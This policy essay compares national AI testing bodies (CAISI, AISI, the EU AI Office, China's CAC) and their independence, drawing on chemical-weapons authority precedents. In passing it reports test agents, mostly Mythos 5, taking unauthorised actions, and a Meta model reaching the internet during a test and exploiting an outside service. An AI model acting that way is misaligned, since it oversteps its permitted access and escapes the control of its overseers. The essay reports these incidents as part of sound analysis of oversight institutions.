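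CAISI also lost control over what it published. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out President Donald Trump's new executive order. The order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

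Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible, partly because its reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models (Budd, 2026). The letter went to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI, received only a copy. Reuters later relayed a report that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in about April to help manage CAISI.

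NIST lists CAISI assessments of three models released since June, all of them Chinese: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. ABC News therefore overstated the change when it reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The latest evaluation of an American model on the list is a joint test with AISI from 2024, so CAISI had published little about American models even before the pause.

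CAISI does test American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published in July, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5 with their safeguards off. CAISI therefore had evidence that the American models were better at hacking, but published its report about the Chinese one. China would have good reason to reject CAISI as a treaty authority even if all its findings were accurate.

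Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models became narrower. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study both and publish its evaluations where appropriate. Khanna also asked Lutnick to justify the two directors' departures and the block on CAISI's reports.

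In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Informal instructions would be hard for Congress to trace, and harder for another government.

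Much of this account relies on unnamed officials, and there is no public evidence that anyone changed a test result. But the record shows that the White House could, without a new law, influence who led CAISI, whom its staff reported to and what it published.

### Could closeness to the president help?

The best argument for moving CAISI closer to the president is that its previous position gave it little influence. Its tests seem to have had hardly any effect on the decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Officials who work beside the president's advisers are more likely to be heard when a dangerous model appears.

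CAISI might also get more money. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte thought it would need close to $100 million a year. But Congress sets the budget, and CAISI had received $10 million a year for three years.

A president needs quick, private advice, but other treaty members need to know that the White House cannot suppress a bad test result. CAISI could send a few advisers to the White House while keeping the people who run and publish the tests under separate management. If its senior officials moved to the White House without that separation, its findings would be less convincing abroad, even if they were more useful in Washington.

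### AISI's publications

AISI has long been close to the centre of government. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Leung is now AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked Leung for building AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. A rule like the nuclear convention's would probably prevent one person from doing both AISI's work and the work on growth zones.

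AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, came from outside government, where he was a technology investor. When he was appointed in 2023, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built the kind of models AISI tests.

AISI publishes far more about American models than CAISI does, including its findings on Mythos and its July report on test agents that acted without permission. But no law requires it to publish anything. Ministers could stop a report because AISI is part of their department. Its confidential agreements with developers probably also restrict what it can reveal.

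Some of AISI's findings appear only in the developers' own documents. Transformer reported that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Readers cannot tell whether AISI found others that the developers left out. Narayan has refused to tell MPs which models AISI is testing.

British ministers have had little reason to interfere with AISI so far, since most of the models it tests belong to American companies. A damaging report on Google DeepMind while ministers were negotiating with Google over a large investment would be a better test of AISI's independence.

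### The AI Office and the Commission's politics

The EU's founding treaties forbid European commissioners to take instructions from any government. This protects the AI Office fairly well from, for example, a French minister who wants to help Mistral.

The AI Office is exposed to the Commission's own priorities. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, promotes European AI companies and proposed the Digital Omnibus, which delayed some of the AI Act's rules. The office itself has an innovation unit. The commissioners, who are politicians, are responsible for any fine the office recommends.

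In September 2025 the Commission delayed a competition fine on Google, reportedly because the trade commissioner worried about tariff talks with the United States. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. The case suggests trade negotiations can affect when the Commission acts, even if the evidence decides the outcome. A delay of a few days might not matter much for a treaty, but a delay until the end of a trade negotiation would.

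The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and without bias. It has no similar rule protecting the AI Office from the rest of the Commission. The act's panel of independent scientists provides some outside pressure, but the Commission decides how to respond to the panel's alerts.

### CAC's two names

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issues rules and fines companies on behalf of the state. Under its other official name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, it serves a Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. Zhuang Rongwen, who became its director in 2018, has also been a deputy head of the party's propaganda department.

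CAC's party role gives it more authority than an ordinary regulator because it can coordinate ministries on behalf of the leadership. The role also makes CAC harder to hold to account. A Chinese company can sue a state agency over a fine, but courts do not generally hear cases against party bodies, and China's freedom of information rules are written for government agencies. Outsiders may not know whether a decision came from the regulator or the party.

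CAC is much less dependent on companies than AISI or CAISI. In 2021 it opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi two days after Didi's shares began trading in New York. A year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion. If a private developer hid a training run from the Chinese government, CAC could probably act quickly and severely.

If the leadership already knew about the run and wanted to hide it, CAC could not credibly contradict the party it serves. Other governments would then have to rely on international inspectors and verification hardware, as they would for any authority under close political control.

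### Dependence on companies

A tester that needs a developer's consent has a reason to avoid offending it. AISI does not seem to have given in to this pressure. Its July report attributed most of the unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and there is no sign that Anthropic restricted AISI's access in response. But with a legal right to test models, AISI would no longer depend on developers' consent.

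CAISI also relies on companies for some of its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISI. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. There is no suggestion that Meta influenced DualChem. A treaty authority would still need to check such a benchmark itself and keep some questions secret, so that no developer could train a model to pass.

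These bodies are also linked to companies through their staff. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to work at OpenAI, as did Leung. Few people outside the leading companies have tested frontier models, so a ban on hiring former employees would exclude much of the available talent. Staff who hope to work for a developer next may be a bigger risk than those who used to work for one.

American ethics law already covers much of the concern about conflicts of interest. It is a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. They must normally stay out of matters involving an employer they left less than a year ago. The usual response to concern about Burns's past at Anthropic would have been to keep Burns from working on Anthropic's models for a while. That is awkward when there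 are only about five leading developers, but other CAISI staff could have tested Anthropic's models.

Shares are a particular problem because early employees of AI companies may own millions of dollars' worth. If the company is private, they may not be able to sell quickly. An authority could require new staff to sell their shares within a fixed time, and keep them away from that company's models until they did.

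British rules are looser once someone leaves. Former officials may have to wait up to two years before taking certain jobs, but for most staff their old department decides, and breaking the rules is not a crime. For two years after leaving, EU officials must tell their institution about any new job, and it can forbid one that conflicts with its interests. A treaty authority could apply the EU rule to anyone who had seen a developer's secrets, and pay people during any waiting period so that the wait didn't put off good candidates.

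### Cheap safeguards

Governments could make these bodies much more independent without creating a new agency. They could, for example, give the director a fixed term of about five years and allow dismissal only for misconduct or inability to do the job. Britain could do this fairly easily through an Act of Parliament. Such protection is less certain to hold in the United States, where the Supreme Court in 2025 let Trump remove members of several independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals in court. Congress could at least require written reasons for removing CAISI's director, to avoid competing accounts like those about Burns.

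A duty to publish would probably help more. A law could require the authority to list each model it tests, within 30 days of the model's release, and to publish a summary of the results, leaving out company secrets and anything that would help an attacker. If a minister blocked a summary, the list would still show that the test had taken place. Under such a law, the administration could not have stopped CAISI's reports in June without breaking it or asking Congress to change it.

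The authority's funding should have its own line in the national budget, as the GDPR requires for data protection authorities. That line could still be part of a ministry's budget, which the Court of Justice accepted in the Austrian case. Any cut by ministers would then be public, and legislators could ask them to explain it. If companies paid fees towards the authority's costs, the law should set the amount so that developers could not negotiate it.

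The authority could also send the international inspectorate a hash of each full test report on the day it finished the report. Inspectors who later read the report at the authority's offices could then tell whether anyone had changed it.

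## Which ministry should host the authority, and should one body do everything?

A foreign ministry should probably deal with the treaty organisation while another department deals with the companies. The United States, China, Germany and Japan run their chemical weapons authorities roughly this way. The choice of that second department matters less than whether its powers are in a statute, because governments rearrange departments far more often than they repeal laws. It is harder to decide whether the people who test models should also be able to force companies to hand over the models.

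### Where eight countries put their chemical weapons authorities

| Country | National authority | Who deals with companies | Type of host |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero | The same department | Energy |
| US | State Department | BIS, in the Commerce Department | Foreign and trade |
| China | A joint meeting of ministries | An office in the industry ministry, with local offices | Industry, with a foreign ministry address |
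| India | An office of the Cabinet Secretariat | The same office | Cabinet office |
| Japan | Foreign, economy and defence ministries together | Economy ministry | Foreign and industry |
| Germany | Foreign Office | BAFA, the export control office | Foreign and trade |
| Canada | Foreign ministry | The same ministry | Foreign |
| Singapore | Singapore Customs | The same agency | Customs |

The foreign ministry has some part in six of the eight countries, but only Canada's also collects the companies' returns. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Canadian National Authority to the Chemical Weapons Convention*, one office in the ministry does everything from licensing the most dangerous chemicals to helping with inspections.

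Germany divides the work. Companies send declarations twice a year to BAFA, which answers to the economy ministry on this subject, according to BAFA's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. BAFA checks the figures, sends them to The Hague and escorts the inspectors. It has to make sure inspectors can use their rights and companies can protect their know-how, and these aims must conflict on some visits.

*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the Chinese authority as a joint meeting of ministries, with an office in the industry ministry for daily work. There are also offices in the provinces, and in cities and counties with a large chemical industry. But the OPCW lists the foreign ministry's address for the Chinese authority. In Japan, three ministries share the role, according to *Chemical Weapons*, a guide from the economy ministry (METI), and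 the OPCW again lists the foreign ministry as the contact.

In Singapore, the foreign ministry leads on the law and customs officers administer it, according to Singapore Customs' *Legislation*. This arrangement could suit AI quite well in a country that imports nearly all its AI chips, because customs records would be a natural starting point for a chip register.

Smaller chemical producers have made other choices. Austrian law names the economy minister as the national authority, according to JUSLINE's *§ 47 AußWG 2011 Nationale Behörde*. OPCW delegate lists place Algeria's implementation committee (OPCW, 2025) and Angola's disarmament authority (OPCW, 2023) in their countries' defence ministries.

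### How State and Commerce share the work

American law makes the Secretary of State the director of the national authority but requires the Secretary to work with the Commerce, Defense and Energy secretaries and the attorney general. President Bill Clinton set out the details in a June 1999 executive order, reprinted in the US Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. Commerce writes the rules for industry, obtains warrants for inspections and can take away a violator's export privileges. State must approve the main reporting rules before Commerce issues them, and sets the deadline for issuing them.

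State also decides, with the other departments, whether disclosing a company's confidential information would be in the national interest. It cannot allow a disclosure that would harm national security or law enforcement. If investigators find a possible crime under the chemical weapons ban, the case goes to the FBI.

A chemical company deals mostly with the Commerce Department. It files its forms with Commerce's BIS, and a Commerce official leads the team that accompanies the inspectors, according to BIS's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)*. The regulations do not cover Defense or Energy department sites, and other agencies can exclude their own sites by notifying State.

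The same split would work for AI. BIS could collect declarations from private data centres, and the Energy Department could declare its own supercomputers, some of which are among the world's largest. State would have to combine the declarations, and other countries would blame it if one was missing. It would therefore need the power to set Commerce a deadline, as it can for chemicals.

### Which ministry suits AI?

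A trade or technology ministry knows which companies to contact. BIS already licenses exports of AI chips, and China's industry ministry licenses companies that rent out data-centre space. But these ministries also want the companies to do well. BIS's *About the CWC* says the bureau aims to demonstrate American compliance while protecting business secrets as far as possible and keeping companies' costs low. METI similarly promises not to burden industry unnecessarily.

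That does little harm with chemicals, because inspectors from The Hague check the tonnage. Inspectors cannot yet check training computation nearly as well. An official who wanted to spare a developer trouble could accept a vague answer about a training run, and people abroad might not notice.

Diplomats have less reason to go easy on companies, since they would have to explain a false declaration to other governments. They might still want to withhold an awkward finding during a negotiation. A bigger problem is that few of them could tell whether 20,000 chips were enough for the training run a company had reported. Canada's foreign ministry can handle chemical declarations because they follow a fixed form that officials can learn to check. An AI authority would have to change its questions as training methods changed, so it would benefit from having engineers in the same building.

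A defence or intelligence ministry has cleared staff and secure buildings, which would reassure developers worried about the security of their model weights. But foreign inspectors would wonder whether their escorts were monitoring them, and an American company that rented chips abroad would be unlikely to want the host country's intelligence service to read its training records. The ministry would probably also have models of its own that it did not want inspectors to see.

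A central office can get answers from any department, but its priorities tend to change with the head of government. India has avoided this so far. Its national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC) has been part of the Cabinet Secretariat since 1997, through several changes of prime minister. It has a chairperson and eight directors, seven of whom come from elsewhere in government, including the home, environment and agriculture ministries and the agency that investigates smuggling. A 2000 act gives NACWC its own functions, including inspecting sites, so its work does not depend on a prime minister's interest in chemicals.

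### AISI moves to the Cabinet Office

Britain chose the central option for AI in July 2026. The Prime Minister broke up the science department and moved AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The Prime Minister set up an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to drive the overall strategy and help the economy grow.

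AISI now has an easier route to the Prime Minister, who read part of its directors' letter to MPs in November. But it shares a department with the officials responsible for getting the civil service to use more AI. If they had just signed a large contract for a company's model, a bad test result for that model would embarrass them.

The reorganisation also scattered other people a treaty authority would need. Telecoms and online safety, which Ofcom regulates, went to the culture department. Science went to the business department, which is also involved in export licensing. Electricity and the chemical weapons authority are in the energy department. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, warned that departments inheriting the science department's work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading'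 other departments, committee chair warns* (2026).

AISI may not stay in the Cabinet Office. On the day it arrived, the government announced that the Investment Security Unit, which screens company takeovers for security risks, would move from the Cabinet Office to the business department. The stated aim was to slim down the centre of government. The unit had been in the Cabinet Office only since 2023. It can keep doing the same job after the move because its powers come from a 2021 act.

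The chemical weapons authority has survived several moves between departments for the same reason. The Chemical Weapons Act gives its powers to "the Secretary of State", an office that several senior ministers hold at once, so Parliament does not have to rewrite the law whenever the authority moves. It was in the energy and climate department in 2009, as DECC reported, and later in the business and energy department, according to BEIS (2018). According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, OPCW inspectors have come to Britain every year since 1997, 227 times in all by the end of 2025.

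AISI has no act behind it. A future prime minister could close it as easily as move it.

### Should CAISI leave the standards institute?

The June draft of the AI Security and Innovation Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow but not require the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move CAISI from NIST to another agency in the department or make it an agency of its own. The Secretary could also recommend new powers and more money, and would have to send any study to Congress within 30 days.

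Two people familiar with the House science committee's discussions told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI from Commerce to the Department of Energy, War (formerly Defense) or State. Those lawmakers worried that Commerce's mission of economic growth could conflict with safety. The study would not cover any of these departments, and Transformer did not expect CAISI to move soon.

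The Department of Energy has the strongest technical case for hosting the authority. It has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, but that agreement would make it a partner of companies it had to check. The State Department has treaty expertise but would have to build a technical office from almost nothing. The War Department has expertise in military uses of AI, but it is also a large customer for AI, and inspectors would have the same doubts about it as about any defence ministry.

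The draft Great American AI Act proposes a more modest change. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Department of Commerce, where it would license and oversee the private organisations that audit models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The export controls of June 2026 suggest that moving an AI body to another ministry would not by itself give it much influence. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. CAISI was already part of the Commerce Department, but that seems to have given it little influence.

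The House bill has a simpler remedy, which would give CAISI a voice in AI policy whichever department housed it. CAISI's director would take part in any White House process on AI policy involving several agencies, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

The bill would also let CAISI share information with similar institutes abroad, except those in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That is one more reason to leave the treaty organisation to the State Department, since an AI treaty without China would miss many of the models it is meant to cover.

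### Should the tester be able to compel companies?

In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a British regulator, partly to close the gap between finding a risk and preventing it. According to MLex, the proposal praised AISI's technical ability but said AISI was cut off from regulatory action. The new regulator would intervene when tests revealed a harm.

The Commons business committee made a similar point in November, when it asked for the government, not the developer, to have the final say on risk. Ritchie argues that AISI's job is to understand dangerous abilities and advise the government, so its existence is no reason not to regulate models. ControlAI would instead turn AISI into an independent regulator.

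The main objection to ControlAI's approach is that companies would become less candid. Today, a developer's engineers may tell AISI that a safeguard looks weak or that a result puzzles them. If AISI could fine the company, its lawyers would want to sit in on those conversations.

Aviation offers some evidence for this fear. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration started a scheme for pilots and controllers to report their own mistakes and near misses. People were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976. It removes the names, and the regulator does not use a report to punish anyone unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The scheme has received well over a million reports.

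AI companies also disclose some incidents voluntarily. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test by the security firm Irregular and exploited a weakness in an outside service, eWeek reported. A company that expected a fine might have been slower to disclose the incident.

But a developer is easier to check than a pilot. If a pilot doesn't report a near miss that no one else saw, the regulator may never find out. A developer has a few important models, and a law can require it to hand over the model, its logs and its test results even if its staff don't come forward. The regulator would still rely on engineers to share their hunches voluntarily.

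A tester's candour is also of little use if it loses access to the models. AISI went without new American models for 17 days in September at the White House's request. In June Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both restricted models for everyone, and users in allied countries had no access until 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. A few days later, the Commons science committee warned that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for access, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

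The paper the University of Surrey announced recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. An AI treaty could contain such guarantees, but each member would still need a domestic body with the power to make its own companies honour them.

The EU's AI Office is the closest existing test of combining examination and enforcement in one body, because it can both examine models and propose fines. Companies still talk to it, though it was not satisfied with what OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their safety incidents. It is too early to know whether the two companies told the office less than they would have told AISI.

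### Three designs

| | One body | Legal authority with a technical institute | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes demands | The testing institute, with new powers | An existing department or regulator | The agency |
| Who tests models | The same institute | The institute, at the authority's request | The agency's own staff |
| Effect on candour | Probably the worst | Smaller, if the law limits what the institute must pass on | Hard to predict, since no relationships exist yet |
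| Time to set up | Short once the law passes | Short once the law passes | Several years |
| Main weakness | Testers may hesitate to punish companies they rely on | Slow handovers and disputes over whose job it was | Takes scarce staff from the institute |
| Closest precedent | The EU's AI Office | Switzerland's chemical weapons authority | Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation |

Suppose a British developer declares that its new model scored low on a test of hacking ability, but AISI gets a much higher score on the same test. If AISI were the only body, it could demand the company's test records the same day. But its staff would also have to decide whether to open a case against engineers who had been helping them the week before.

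With a separate legal authority, AISI would report the difference and the authority would demand the records, setting a deadline and threatening a penalty. AISI's engineers would then read the records. This might take a few days longer, but AISI's staff would not have to make the threats themselves.

Switzerland works like this for chemicals. Its national authority is a working group within the government, according to Lexaris. Under Lexaris' *Verordnung über die Kontrolle von Chemikalien*, the Spiez Laboratory, a government institute specialising in chemical weapons, receives companies' declarations and checks them on the instructions of the economic affairs secretariat. The laboratory also designs the forms and sets the deadlines, which seems sensible because the people who check the declarations know best what to ask.

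Whether this design works for AI depends on what the institute must report to the authority. Companies will treat the institute as the regulator if it must report everything, but the authority may never hear about the worst cases if the institute can choose what to report. The law could require the institute to report a false declaration, an undeclared training run, a serious incident or a refused test. The institute could keep engineers' doubts and half-finished experiments to itself unless they pointed to one of those.

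The institute would also need binding obligations to the authority: a number of staff it must keep available, deadlines for urgent tests, and a rule that a minister's other requests do not come first. In Britain, an ordinary contract would not be enough, because AISI and a government department are both part of the Crown, which cannot sue itself. Any agreement between them would rest on goodwill, so these terms should be in the act that creates the authority. In the United States, BIS and CAISI are both in the Commerce Department, so the Commerce Secretary could quickly order them to cooperate, but the next secretary could easily cancel the order.

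A new agency would have the clearest mandate and could be the most independent. But it would have to hire from the small group of people who can test frontier models, many of whom already work at AISI or CAISI. For the first few years, the country might have two weak bodies instead of one good one.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation began in 2011 as part of the health and safety regulator and became independent in 2014. After Britain decided to leave Euratom, Parliament passed a law on nuclear safeguards in 2018, and at the end of 2020 the office took over checking operators' accounts of nuclear material for the International Atomic Energy Agency. It now inspects sites, enforces the rules and prepares the reports for the agency.

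A country could do the same for AI by starting with a legal authority and a separate institute, then merging them once there were enough staff for both jobs. It should probably wait until the authority had handled a few refusals by companies. By then officials would know how much of the institute's information companies had volunteered, and how much it could get by demanding it.
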